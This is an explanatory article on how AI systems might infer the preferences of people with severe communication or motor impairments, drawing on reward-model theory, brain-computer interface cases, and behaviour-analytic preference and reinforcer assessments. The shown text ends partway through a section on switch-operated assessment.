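# Learning the preferences of people who cannot easily express them: how AI systems can ask, infer and check

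## Who has trouble expressing preferences, and what does an AI system need from them?

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies how systems can work out what people want and act on it. Systems usually learn this through language, when people type instructions, score answers or say which of two replies they prefer. Some people can do very little of this. A stroke can leave a person awake but paralysed, dementia can make someone lose the words for things, and a child with severe brain damage may never have learned any words. These people still have likes and dislikes, but others decide every day what they eat, who washes them and whether the television stays on.

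More than 97 million people worldwide cannot rely on speech alone to make themselves understood, according to *Priorities for Future AAC Research and Development* (2024), a white paper from the RERC on AAC, a US research centre. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers all the methods that supplement or replace speech, from gestures and picture boards to speech-generating devices. Only about 10% of the adults with disabilities who need AAC have access to it. The worldwide total is rough and, according to the paper, better data are needed on who belongs in it. The total also includes people whose difficulties have little in common, so a method that suits a paralysed engineer may be useless to someone who has never understood a question.

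### What counts as a preference

Here, a preference is a person's tendency to favour one option over another, which an observer infers from choices, reactions or statements. If a carer holds out juice and water and a man takes the juice, that is a momentary choice, and he might have made it because he was thirsty or because that glass was nearer. If he takes juice on most days, from either hand, he probably has a lasting liking for it. His considered wish is what he wants once he understands the options and their consequences, including, say, that juice upsets his stomach. His welfare is what is good for him, whether he wants it or not.

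Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes similar distinctions for AI systems in general. A system could follow a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their well-being, or moral values, which matter less here. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences should carry much weight by themselves, because people sometimes choose what harms them. Behaviour also reveals preferences only about choices a person has actually faced. And people who have had little may come to want less, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen.

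Those last two worries are especially serious for someone whose carers have made most decisions for years. If nobody has ever offered them coffee, their contentment with the usual tea is almost no evidence of how they feel about coffee. A system should still consider preferences rather than go straight to welfare. The accounts of well-being that Gabriel describes as most widespread include autonomy, so overriding what a person wants in itself reduces their welfare.

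### How AI systems learn what people want

The simplest way to express a preference is to give an instruction, such as "play some music". The system still has to guess which music, but those three words greatly narrow the options. People can also give feedback, and *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes several kinds. People can label examples with the right answer. They can demonstrate a task for the system to copy, but not if they cannot move. They can score a single output, though most people find it hard to keep their scores consistent. Or they can compare two outputs and pick the better one, which is quicker and usually easier.

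Comparisons are behind much of the training of modern chatbots. Developers collect many of them and use them to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will approve of an output. A common version assumes that every option has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores sets the odds of each choice:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A is one point ahead, they pick it about 73% of the time, and if it is two points ahead, about 88%. Training adjusts the predicted scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. The developers can then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score well.

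People split their choices evenly between two options when they like both equally, but also when they don't understand the question or are too tired to care. The formula assigns equal scores in each case. Comparisons also lose information about how strong a preference is. Ji and colleagues repeat an example in which option A is always worth 1, while option B is worth 10 on 40% of occasions and nothing on the rest. A wins most head-to-head comparisons, although B is worth four times as much on average.

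All of this assumes that the person can answer many questions, that the system knows what each answer means (for example, that "yes" means yes), and that the answer is the person's own rather than a helper's guess or a product of the software. Hardly anyone states these assumptions because ordinary users satisfy them so easily.

A reward model pools the judgments of many annotators, so no single user has to answer many questions. This works tolerably for people who resemble the annotators, though Ji and colleagues count it as a weakness that one reward model may not capture the values of a diverse society. People who cannot annotate are missing from the pool altogether, and the average preference of those who can is a poor guide to how one of them wants to be positioned in bed.

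### People with language but little movement

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a progressive disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem and leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed, often able only to blink and move their eyes up and down. Voity, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome*, describe the usual ways these patients communicate. A patient may blink once for no and twice for yes, or choose letters on a transparent board by looking at them. A switch, which is a button or sensor that turns one movement the person controls into an input, can be mounted on glasses and respond to a blink. When no movement is reliable, the remaining option is a brain-computer interface, a device that turns recorded brain activity into text, speech or commands.

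*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man with ALS who had lost even reliable eye movement. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his motor cortex, and he learned to raise or lower the firing rate of a few neurons, guided by a tone that rose and fell with it. A synthesised voice read out groups of letters, then single letters, and he held the tone high for yes or low for no. He asked for goulash soup and then pea soup, for an album by Tool, played loud, and for his small son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him.

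He averaged about one character a minute. At that speed the soup order, 33 characters in German, takes half an hour. He produced intelligible text on 44 of the 107 days on which he tried to spell. In the tone-matching exercises that preceded spelling, he missed the target about 13% of the time, so even a yes or no was somewhat noisy. His soup order was still specific, but an AI system can't assume that he is able to give many answers. A few hundred pairwise comparisons, which are easy for an ordinary user, would take up weeks of his conversation.

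A diagnosis alone does not show that a person communicates slowly. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has ALS and works full time using an implant that decodes his attempts to speak. *在家也能用的脑机装置问世* (赵, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, reports more than 3,800 hours of home use over nearly two years and 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. Of those sentences, 92% were rated at least "mostly correct". A person who talks at that speed can answer many questions. By November 2026, researchers had also turned one man's brain signals directly into audible speech and enabled a trained singer with ALS to sing a scale (*Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing*, The Straits Times, 2026). But these results come from a few volunteers, and Harrell's carers needed training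 to run the system.

The other assumptions mostly hold for this group. Voity and colleagues note that many locked-in patients have lasting trouble with complex sentences, working memory or problem solving, so their language is intact to varying degrees. Software that completes a slow speller's sentences can also make it unclear who wrote a message. And someone has to notice that the patient is conscious. According to the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, doctors may mistake the condition for a coma. A relative makes the diagnosis in 55% of cases, and the treating physicians make it in 23%.

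This is the smallest of the groups. Norway's national register held 51 people with complete or incomplete locked-in syndrome in 2021, in a population of 5.5 million, just under one in 100,000. ALS is more common. Vasta, Callegaro and colleagues (2025), in *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Prevalence Projection in 2040*, cite European registry figures of 7 to 9 cases per 100,000 people, and project that about 33,100 people in the United States were living with ALS in 2024. Many people with ALS can still talk, so the ALS figures overstate how many need help with communication at any one time.

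### People who can move but whose language is limited or uncertain

Imagine a woman with dementia who walks to the kitchen by herself. A carer asks if she would like tea, and she says yes. The carer then asks if she would rather have coffee, and she says yes again. When the tea arrives, she pushes it away.

She has given three answers in a couple of minutes, but nobody knows which of them to believe. Her two yeses may show acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes whatever the question. She may have forgotten the first question by the time she heard the second. Or she may have wanted tea but found this cup too hot. People with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, typically from a stroke, may also say a different word from the one they intended. So a system can't assume it knows what an answer means. That mistake is easy to miss because a spoken yes looks like perfectly good data,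 and a chatbot would simply take the tea order.

Pushing the cup might be the best evidence of the three. People in this group can reach for things, hold on to them, hand them back and walk away, and behavioural tests use these actions.

This is probably the largest group, and the hardest to count. *Oral language interventions can improve language outcomes in children with neurodevelopmental disorders*, a systematic review, cites an estimate that intellectual disability alone affects 1–3% of the population. Other estimates are lower. *Prevalence estimation of intellectual disability using national administrative and household survey data* cites a meta-analysis with a range of 0.05–1.55%, and arrives at 0.5% from a household survey that recorded intellectual disability separately from learning, social or behavioural difficulties. Much of the spread comes from how researchers define intellectual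 disability. All these figures cover mild to profound disability, and many people at the mild end can say what they want, so the number whose answers are uncertain must be much smaller. Dementia and stroke add people whom none of these figures include.

### People with little movement and little language

People with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities have very severe cognitive disability and severe motor impairment, often with impaired sight or hearing. Mansell (2010), in *Raising our sights*, a review of services for the English health department, writes that they typically understand very little language and express themselves without words, or with only a few words or symbols. He adds that they form relationships, make choices and enjoy activities, and that many could learn to use a device that conveys at least one important message. One such device is a single switch that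 plays a recorded "more".

In *Eye-tracking-based experimental paradigm to assess social-emotional abilities in young individuals*, Cavadini, Courbois and Gentaz (2022) showed nine such children and teenagers pairs of images and recorded where they looked. One, whom they call Suzan, was nearly nine. She had suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen at four months and reacted only minimally to sights and sounds. Over five sessions, she spent 55%, 25%, 68%, 18% and 42% of the time looking at the screen. An observer who saw only the fourth session might have concluded that nothing interested her. Mike, aged 15 and with the same broad diagnosis, directed his gaze so precisely that he had begun learning to choose pictograms with it, but the share of time he spent looking at the screen still ranged from 30% to 89%.

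Every assumption is doubtful here. Answers are scarce because each session lasted only six to ten minutes and the experimenter had to wait until a child was well and alert enough. Getting at least five sessions from each of the nine children took three months. The meaning of the answers is also uncertain. A longer look shows that the child can tell two pictures apart and that one of them holds attention, but not that the child wants what is in that picture.

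The decoders in the speech implants learn what a person's signals mean from examples in which the researchers already know what the person is trying to say. The man with ALS described in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* needed only 30 minutes of attempted speech before the system reached 99.6% accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary. This method doesn't work for Suzan. Nobody can ask her to produce a "yes", so a decoder would have no known examples of her yes to learn from.

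That leaves the people around her, such as parents and care staff, who often act as proxies. A proxy is a person or a model that answers on someone else's behalf. Mansell thinks those who love and care for a person can often read their mood and preferences, and years of daily contact probably do teach them something. But when a proxy interprets a glance as "yes", the answer is partly the proxy's own. Cavadini and colleagues cite earlier research in which rankings based on the opinions of people who were asked did not consistently match the results of directly observing approach and avoidance.

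Mansell estimates that this group includes just over 16,000 adults in England, with a projected rise to just over 22,000 by 2026. A British government analysis updated in 2020, *Chapter 1* on education and children's social care, lists 10,032 children in England in 2018 with profound and multiple learning difficulties, the usual British name for the condition. The group has no sharp boundary. In *Looking back, looking forward*, Maes, Nijs and colleagues (2021) report that some researchers require a profound motor disability, while others accept a wider mix of sensory, physical and health problems. They also report that standard IQ tests give no valid result for people who can neither speak nor point.

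## How can preferences be tested without words?

A preference assessment is a structured test that presents options and records which ones the person approaches, chooses or uses. Behaviour analysts, who study how the consequences of an action affect whether people repeat it, developed the main versions in the 1980s and 1990s for people with severe and profound intellectual disabilities. They mostly wanted to find rewards to use in teaching. When a student can't say what he likes, the people around him often guess wrong.

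The tests work without language because people receive what they choose. A carer can hold out a cup of juice and a cup of water, then hand over whichever one the person reaches for. The person only has to see the cups, move towards one and learn that reaching brings a drink. If the carer asked "juice or water?" instead, the answer would only be useful if the person understood both words. Annotators who compare two chatbot answers, by contrast, are usually not affected by either answer.

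### One item at a time

In 1985 Pace, Ivancic and colleagues tested which of 16 items six children with profound intellectual disability preferred. An assessor put one item at a time in front of the child, waited 5 seconds and noted whether the child approached it. The assessor presented each item ten times, for a total of 160 presentations per child. The researchers called an item preferred if the child approached it at least eight times out of ten.

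But a child might reach for anything that appears in front of him, whether or not he cares about it. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which the children could earn the items. They picked a target action for each child and tested whether it became more frequent when it earned a preferred item. The preferred items generally had this effect, which makes them reinforcers. One boy, Mick, had not approached hugs often enough for them to count as preferred, yet he did more of the target action when it earned him a hug. Perhaps it is less natural to reach for a hug than for a toy. Either way, a low approach score is fairly weak evidence that someone doesn't want something.

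High scores can mislead too, because some people approach nearly everything. If a woman reaches for 14 of the 16 items every time, the assessor can infer that she probably dislikes the other two, but can't tell which of the 14 she likes most.

Showing items one at a time is still useful when someone cannot compare several at once. Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026), in *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, tested four care-home residents. One of them, Nina, was 91 and could not move her head well enough to look along a row of objects. The researchers showed her seven items in turn, asked if she liked each one, and gave her 30 seconds with anything she touched, pointed at, picked up or asked for. A session took four to eight minutes.

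### Two items at a time

In 1992 Fisher, Piazza and colleagues began offering people two items at once and giving them only the one they approached first. Someone who would reach for either item on its own had to choose between them. This distinguished more clearly between people's preferences than presenting items singly did, and it better predicted which items they would work for. The method became known as paired-stimulus assessment, and in it the assessor pairs every item with every other.

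The Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Paired Stimulus (PS) Preference Assessment Session Description* is a protocol based on that study, for professionals with some experience. Staff begin with 6 to 12 items, interviewing the carers first if they don't know the person well. All the items should be things the person might like, because the test only ranks them against each other, and one would still come first if the person disliked them all. The person then samples every item, because otherwise the test would mostly measure which items were familiar. Staff demonstrate how each toy works, and if the person doesn't approach it within 5 seconds, they prompt a brief try.

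The assessor next shuffles a stack of cards, one for each pair, and works through them as follows:

1. Hold the two items about two feet from the person and two feet apart.
2. If the person approaches one within 5 seconds, hand it over for about 30 seconds, or until they have eaten it, and put the other out of sight.
3. If the person approaches neither, take both away, let them sample each for 5 seconds, and offer the pair again.
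4. If the person avoids an item, remove it for 5 seconds and then offer the pair again.
5. If the second attempt also produces no choice, go on to the next card.

An observer scores each response with one of four codes. Approach means moving any part of the body towards the item, for example moving a hand at least 6 inches or leaning over by 4 or 5 inches. Looking at the item continuously for 3 seconds also counts as approach. Consumption means using the item as intended, such as eating a biscuit without spitting it out, or rocking and humming to music. Avoidance includes pushing the item away, throwing it, turning the body away within 3 seconds, crying and saying "no". No response means no reaction within 5 seconds. If someone approaches an item and then throws it, the observer records both codes, and the item gets no credit for that trial.

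Exact distances and durations make it easier for two observers to agree, but some definitions are generous. A 3-second look counts as an approach, though as with Suzan it may show only attention. Social contact counts as consumed if the person tolerates it for 3 seconds without pushing or pulling away, so someone who finds it hard to pull away could get a high score for a touch they only put up with. This is one reason to distrust these scores for people who move very little.

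### A worked example

Suppose an assessor tests a man called Tom on music, bubbles, a massage cushion, a ball, a picture book and hand cream. These six items make 15 pairs, because n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each item appears in five of the 15.

Tom takes the music in all five pairs that include it. He takes the bubbles over the ball, the book and the cream, and the cushion over the bubbles, the book and the cream. He takes the ball over the cushion and the book. When the assessor holds out the ball and the cream, he grabs the cream and throws it on both attempts. When the assessor offers the book and the cream, he does nothing on either attempt.

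The score for each item is the number of pairs in which Tom approached and consumed it, divided by five.

| Item | Pairs in which Tom chose and used it | Score | Pairs in which he avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0 |
| Bubbles | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 |
| Massage cushion | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 |
| Ball | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 |
| Picture book | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Hand cream | 0 of 5 | 0% | 1 |

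The music comes first, the bubbles and the cushion tie for second, the ball is fourth, and the book and the cream tie for last. The Kennedy Krieger Institute generally treats items above 80% as highly preferred, so only the music qualifies.

The tie between the book and the cream at the bottom of the ranking is misleading. Tom never objected to the book, and he might enjoy it on an afternoon when there is no music, but he threw the cream across the room. The percentages don't show this difference, so the avoidance codes are worth keeping next to the ranking.

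Tom's choices in the middle of the table are also inconsistent. He took the bubbles over the ball, the ball over the cushion, and the cushion over the bubbles, so no single ranking fits all three choices. He may like these items about equally, or he may have been looking out of the window during one of the trials. The assessor can't tell which from only one trial per pair.

Worse, Tom might just take whatever is on his right. Fifteen trials could then produce a convincing ranking that reflects only where the assessor held each item. Counterbalancing prevents this by varying the position or order of options, so that a habit cannot be mistaken for a preference. *The effect of magnitude on the displacement of leisure items* offered each of 15 pairs twice, with every item appearing on both sides. Someone who always reached to the right would take every item in five of its ten trials, so the habit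 would show up as a score of 50% for every item.

This doubles the work. The same researchers ran separate tests for food, leisure items and a mixture of the two, each three times in a row, which comes to 270 choices per participant within three weeks. Even the basic version takes much longer as items are added. With up to 5 seconds to choose and 30 seconds of access per pair, six items (15 pairs) take about nine minutes and 12 items (66 pairs) take nearly 40.

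### Quicker formats

DeLeon and Iwata (1996), in *Evaluation of a multiple-stimulus presentation format for assessing reinforcer preferences*, tried presenting all the items together. In a multiple-stimulus assessment without replacement, the assessor lays five or six items in a row and asks the person to pick one. The person has it for about 30 seconds, and then the assessor removes it from the test. The assessor moves the item at the left end of the row to the right end, so that every item changes position, and asks again. This continues until no items are left or the person stops choosing.

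A choice from a full row of six items gives more information than a choice from a pair. If Tom picks the music first, we can infer that he prefers it to the other five items, and that he prefers his next pick to the remaining four. Five choices therefore imply his preference in all 15 possible pairs. This assumes that Tom looked at every item before reaching for one, and that hearing 30 seconds of music didn't change what he wanted next.

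With seven participants, DeLeon and Iwata found moderate to high correlations between these rankings and the ones from pairs. The new test took less than half as long and identified a similar number of reinforcers. A version in which they put the chosen item back on the table missed some items that people later worked for, probably because a person with a clear favourite can choose it every time and reveal nothing about the rest.

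The multiple-stimulus shortcut sometimes fails to produce a clear ranking. *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency* describes a girl called Farah, whose clinicians ran the test twice on six toys and couldn't make out an order. They then offered the toys in pairs, using each pair twice, and after 30 trials had a ranking with bubbles first and a book last.

In both formats the assessor keeps taking items away from the person, which can cause trouble. In *The effects of preference assessment type on problem behavior*, Tung, Donaldson and Kahng studied people whose problem behaviour typically gets them access to objects, and found that pairs and multiple-stimulus rows set off more of it than free-operant observation did. In a free-operant assessment, which Roane and colleagues developed into a brief test in 1998, the assessor puts everything out, lets the person do as they like for several minutes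 without taking anything back, and times how long they spend with each item. This can be the worse choice for children who misbehave to get attention, though, because the assessor gives them less of it. Bigwood and colleagues cite earlier research that found this.

Free access also gives the assessor less information. If a person spends the whole session with one book, the assessor can identify a favourite but cannot rank the other six items. The results vary more from one occasion to the next, too. *A Comparison of Preference-Assessment Methods* (2016) reports repeated tests of six people, five of them autistic, in which pairs and multiple-stimulus rows gave the most stable rankings.

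| Format | Length with six items | What the assessor learns | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single item | 6 presentations per round, often over many rounds | Which items the person approaches at all | Notice one item and approach it |
| Pairs | 15 trials, or 30 with the sides swapped | A full ranking, usually stable | Compare two items, give one up and hand the other back |
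| Several items, without replacement | 5 or 6 choices per round, usually over two or three rounds | A full ranking, usually stable | Look along the whole row and hand each item back |
| Free access | Often 5 to 10 minutes | The favourite, and how long it holds attention | Start an activity without a prompt |

### Choices that are not about the items

Bigwood and colleagues matched the test format to each resident. Dorothy and Luka could look along a row of items and enjoyed comparing things, so the researchers gave them the multiple-stimulus test. Anna walked about easily but talked so much that the researchers doubted she would choose from a row, so they gave her free access to seven items for ten minutes.

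All four residents could speak in full sentences, and the tests mostly agreed with what they and their carers said they liked. Some choices, though, had little to do with the objects. Dorothy, who was 96, asked how much the researchers were selling the items for. She picked the drawing pad in several sessions, but the researchers found it unused when they came back. They suspected that she was being polite. They began later sessions by explaining that somebody else had already paid for the items, that nothing was for sale, and that she would offend nobody by disliking them. After that, she chose the drawing materials only once, as her last pick.

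Anna hardly touched anything at first because she wanted to talk to the researcher. When the researchers gave her ten minutes of conversation before the test and then pretended to be busy with paperwork, she spent an average of 58% of the session with a book she had completely ignored in the earlier sessions. A system that watched only those earlier sessions would have inferred that Anna doesn't like reading. However, her time with the book ranged from 4% to 82% of a session, and four people are too few to establish which adjustments work in general.

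### Will the person work for it?

A person may take an item only because it is there. To check whether they value it, researchers use a reinforcer assessment, a follow-up test of whether a person will act to obtain an item they seemed to prefer. The researchers choose a simple action, such as touching a card, and count how often the person does it without a reward. Then they start giving the person the item for doing it. If the rate rises, falls when the researchers stop giving the item, and rises again when they resume, the item is very probably the cause.

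Researchers can also offer two such actions side by side, each of which earns a different item. Piazza, Fisher and colleagues (1996), in *Using a choice assessment to predict reinforcer effectiveness*, did this to test whether an item's rank in a choice test predicts how well it works as a reinforcer. They ranked items as high, middle or low, then let four clients work for items from different groups. High-ranked items were effective reinforcers for all four clients. Middle-ranked items worked for two clients, but only when the alternative was a low-ranked item. Low-ranked items did not work when a higher-ranked item was available.

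A carer would be wrong to remove everything in the bottom third of the list from the room on the basis of that result alone, as Roscoe and colleagues found in *Relative versus absolute reinforcement effects* (1999). They tested eight people with intellectual disabilities on single items and on pairs, and looked for items that a person approached every time they appeared alone but chose in at most a quarter of their pairs. These were things the person always reached for unless something they liked more was next to them.

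The researchers then let each person work for either a favourite or one of these losing items. Seven of the eight consistently worked for the favourite. When the researchers took the favourite away and left only the losing item to earn, six of the seven worked as hard for it as they had for the favourite. The losing item had no effect for the seventh.

An item can rank last against the alternatives (low relative preference) and still be something the person wants very much when it is the only thing on offer (high absolute value). Carers need to know both. If someone's favourite film is unavailable, for example, the carer needs to know whether that person would be glad of the second-best one or would rather have silence.

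Pairwise comparisons alone cannot show how much a person likes any item. A man who loves all six of his items could make the same choices as a man who can barely stand any of them. The formula that many reward models use has the same limit. It depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every item's score leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

Another way to measure absolute value is a progressive-ratio schedule, which increases the number of actions needed for each successive reward. A person might have to press a button once for the first 30 seconds of music, then twice, then four times, until they give up. The point where they stop is a rough measure of how much they value the item. *Evaluation of Absolute and Relative Reinforcer Value Using Progressive-Ratio Schedules* (Francisco, Borrero and Sy, 2008) applied this method to both high- and low-ranked items. A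 person may also stop because pressing is tiring, so the results are hard to compare between people with different physical abilities.

### Testing preferences for company

An assessment can rank only the items that the assessors include. Nina spent little time with any of her seven items, and she kept telling the researchers that she was lonely. "No one here talks to me," she said. She may have been indifferent to the newspaper and the yoga. She seemed to want conversation, which was not one of the items.

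Interactions are harder to test than objects because an assessor can't hold out two of them for a person to choose between. *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment* (Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer, 2026) used photographs instead. The participants were two autistic boys at a residential school, Marley, aged 17, and Alex, aged 14. Each photo showed the experimenter doing something with the boy, such as giving him a high-five. The boy touched one of two photos and immediately got the interaction it showed for 3 to 5 seconds. One card was blank, and touching it got him no interaction.

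The researchers interviewed carers and filmed them with the boys to decide what to photograph. They also had an experimenter turn away from each boy for two five-minute sessions and counted what the boy asked for. The results from these three sources did not always match the final ranking. Eye contact was among the interactions Marley's carers gave him most often, but he chose it in only 22% of the pairs that included it, compared with 92% for head rubs. Comments about his schedule were among the things Alex requested most when the experimenter turned away from him, but they came last of his seven interactions in the photo test, at 32%. His favourite in that test was a game in which the experimenter repeated his phrases in the same tone of voice.

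The researchers then let the boys earn interactions by touching coloured targets. When both head rubs and eye contact were available, Marley touched the head-rub target about 13 times a minute and ignored the one for eye contact. When the choice was between eye contact and nothing, he touched the eye-contact target about six times a minute. Alex barely touched the target for schedule comments while the copying game was available, but touched it 17 to 20 times a minute when the game wasn't. Roscoe and colleagues had found the same pattern with objects a quarter of a century earlier. Newman and colleagues point out that without the second part of the test, they would have wrongly concluded that the lower-ranked interactions had no value.

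In the photo test, neither boy ever chose the blank card, so even the least popular interaction ranked above nothing. Including a "nothing" option is an easy way to give a ranking a zero point. Items that beat it are probably welcome, and an item that loses to it is one to stop offering. The option doesn't measure how much someone wants an item, but without it, paired comparisons can't show whether they want either item at all. An AI system that learns from comparisons could include the same option.

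The favourites also helped with learning. The boys practised eight-step tasks, first with LEGO and then with useful jobs such as stuffing envelopes or adding a number to a phone's contact list. In all eight comparisons, they mastered the task that earned their favourite interaction before the other tasks. The advantage ranged from tiny (23 trials against 25 and 26 for one of Marley's sets) to large (43 against 66 and 73 for one of Alex's). The boys did not reliably learn faster with lower-ranked interactions than with no interaction. Those interactions may have been too weak to help, or the design may have hidden their effect, since the boys switched rapidly between tasks and got plenty of attention in every session.

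Both boys could talk, and both first had to show that they could match a spoken description to a photo at least 90% of the time. This requirement seriously limits who can be tested with photos, because a photo of a head rub is only an option for someone who knows what it stands for, and people with the least language may not. For those who don't, assessors have to offer the interaction itself and observe the reaction, as with Mick and his hug.

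Who runs the test also matters. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* describes a similar test with short moving images, seven interactions and a no-interaction option. The researchers had an assistant run it instead of the therapist whose sessions they were studying, because the test itself might have changed how much time the participant chose to spend with the therapist. By the same logic, someone who likes head rubs from one familiar experimenter may not like them from a new member of staff.

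General rules about what people enjoy are a poor substitute for testing. DeZayas, Pendergrass and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Social Consequences for Task Completion in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, let six autistic participants choose what they would receive while they worked on an academic task. Five spent more time on the side where they got praise than on the side with no interaction, and five favoured conversation about a topic they liked over no interaction. A teacher who relied on these majorities would still probably misjudge one student in six.

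### Software that guides the assessor

All these protocols depend on an assessor who keeps to the timings, moves the items around and adds up the scores correctly. Many professionals who could run the tests don't do so regularly. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence on the Efficacy of Preference Assessments* (Griffen, Lorah and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which the main barrier was lack of time, followed by not knowing the procedure.

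Griffen and colleagues tested whether a tablet app called GAINS could help assessors run preference assessments. The app, which they classify as AI, guides the assessor through each step by headset and on screen, responds to what the assessor enters, and ranks the items at the end. Experts must set it up beforehand. Five trainee speech-language pathologists, none of whom had run a preference assessment before, carried out multiple-stimulus tests with the app on some days and with written instructions and a paper data sheet on others. Each test had three rounds with five items.

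An observer marked the trainees on 137 components of the procedure. They got about 94% right with the app and 84% with paper, but the gain varied widely. Jill improved by 19 percentage points, while Yazmina, who was already very good on paper, improved by less than 3. The most common mistake on paper was to take the chosen item back too soon. Some trainees also forgot to rotate the row, which risks mistaking a favourite position for a favourite toy.

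The difference in scoring was much larger. Trainees miscalculated the results in 16 of 35 sessions with paper, but made no errors with the app. One trainee, Adriana, miscalculated all of hers on paper. A wrong total can put the wrong item at the top, which wastes the careful observation behind it. One trainee was pleased not to have to do the math. The app also cut the average test from about 19 minutes to 13, not counting the few minutes needed to enter a new person and their items.

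Much of this may not have required AI. A timer, a prompt to rotate the items and a spreadsheet formula might have prevented many of these mistakes, but the study compared the app only with paper. The observers also knew which method each trainee was using, and the main observer had worked on an earlier study of the app.

A bigger limitation is that none of the people who made the choices had a disability. In most sessions an adult played the part of a child and followed a script that specified which items to pick, when to hesitate and when to grab two at once. The remaining sessions were with two typically developing boys, aged four and five. Scripts were a sensible way to give every trainee the same task, but they removed the hardest part of the job. The actors reached clearly for an item, but in a real assessment the assessor may have to decide whether a small hand movement was a reach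 at all. The app bases its ranking on whatever the assessor enters.

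## For whom do these tests fail, and why?

To take part in a standard preference assessment, a person has to reach, lean or at least look steadily at something within about 5 seconds. Many people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities can't do this reliably. *Conducting Preference Assessments and Reinforcer Testing for Individuals With Profound Multiple Disabilities* (2001), a review of 13 studies of this group, concluded that procedures designed for people with less severe disabilities don't always find items that work as consistent reinforcers. The tests can also give misleading results for people who can reach reliably. For example, they may always reach to the left, or pick food when it is offered alongside other items.

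### People who barely move

Ivancic and Bailey (1996), in *Current Limits to Reinforcer Identification for Some Persons with Profound Multiple Disabilities*, tested 15 people with profound intellectual disabilities. Staff had identified ten of them as having chronic training needs. These ten responded slowly, and observers saw them move in about half of the short observation intervals, compared with 99% for the other five.

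The researchers presented items one at a time and counted smiles and head turns as well as reaching. All five of the more mobile people approached at least one item on 80% or more of its presentations, but only two of the other ten did. When the researchers then made an item the reward for a simple, low-effort action, four of the five more mobile people performed the action more often, but none of the other ten did.

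Those ten people may well have had preferences that the tests missed. Saunders and Saunders, in *Innovation of a Reinforcer Preference Assessment with the Difficult to Test*, point out that the reinforcer test had as few as three 10-minute sessions per condition, although some participants moved slowly. Someone who needs a minute to move an arm has few chances to learn that moving it has an effect. The equipment can also be too hard to use. In *Computer-Assisted Learning for Adults with Profound Multiple Disabilities* (2004), five adults pressed switches in response to photographs of things they liked, and two of them responded much more once they had easier switches. An observer might have mistaken their earlier low response for a lack of interest in the photographs.

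Counting more kinds of behaviour as signs of preference doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Preferences and Reinforcers for Students With Profound Multiple Disabilities* (2001) describes two experiments that changed the format, the items and the behaviours that counted. The researchers found more preferences, but no additional effective rewards. According to Saunders and Saunders, all six participants had at least one apparently preferred item, but for all six the items worked inconsistently as rewards or not at all.

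McBride (2003), in *Identifying person preference in individuals with a profound learning disability*, studied 17 adults and found that systematic testing was of limited use without prior training. Noting preferences during other activities seemed to suit more people, but McBride had no measure of whether those observations were valid. Problems collecting the data also ruled out formal statistics, so these are only tentative trends.

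The most encouraging results come from *Passive and Active Approach Responses in Preference Assessment for Children* (Spevack, Wright and colleagues, 2008), a study of only three children at a school in Winnipeg, none of whom could walk. The least mobile, a five-year-old boy, moved in only 3% of observation intervals. The researchers presented up to 12 activities, such as music, a scented candle or a vibrating pillow, ten times each, and gave the child a minute to respond. They counted reaching and touching separately from "passive" responses, which were looking at the activity, turning towards it, smiling and laughing.

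Two of the children seldom reached for anything and the five-year-old never did, so reaching could not be used to rank the activities. The passive responses produced a ranking for each child. A ten-year-old boy responded every time the experimenter rubbed his hands while talking to him, and never to a warm facecloth. For a nine-year-old girl, the same activity ranked last, at 9%.

The children's teacher, who had worked with them for three years on average, had also ranked the activities. The researchers compared her rankings with the test results using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.05, 0.32 and −0.08. So either the teacher or the test was wrong about what these children liked, and only a further check could show which.

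Only two of the children were available for that check. Each press of a switch gave them 15 seconds of an activity. Each child had two 15-minute sessions with their highest-ranked activity and two with their lowest-ranked. In total, the girl pressed about 13 times for her highest-ranked activity and 3 times for her lowest-ranked. The five-year-old boy pressed about seven times for his highest-ranked activity and eight times for his lowest-ranked. The researchers never measured how often he pressed when the switch did not start an activity, so he may have wanted both activities or neither.

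His ranking may also reflect what caught his eye rather than what he liked, because nearly all his passive responses were looks or turns. His top activity was a green flashlight shone in his face, and his bottom one was a hand rub. A light in the face attracts the eyes whether or not a child enjoys it, and a hand rub offers little to look at. The ten-year-old's responses were mostly signs of happiness, which are probably better evidence of liking, but he was the child who missed the reinforcer test. Observers agreed on 99% of the passive responses, which shows that they saw the same looks but not whether those looks meant a child liked the activity.

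Of the 13 people with minimal movement in these two studies, a reinforcer test confirmed the ranking of exactly one.

### One movement can be enough

Some people can't reach for objects but can reliably move one part of the body, which is enough to work a switch. In *Evaluation of Reinforcer Preferences for Profoundly Handicapped Students*, Wacker, Berg and colleagues (1985) taught five students to operate a switch by raising an arm or their head. At first the switches did nothing. When the researchers connected them to battery-operated toys and other devices, all five held the movement for much longer, and some responded differently to different devices.

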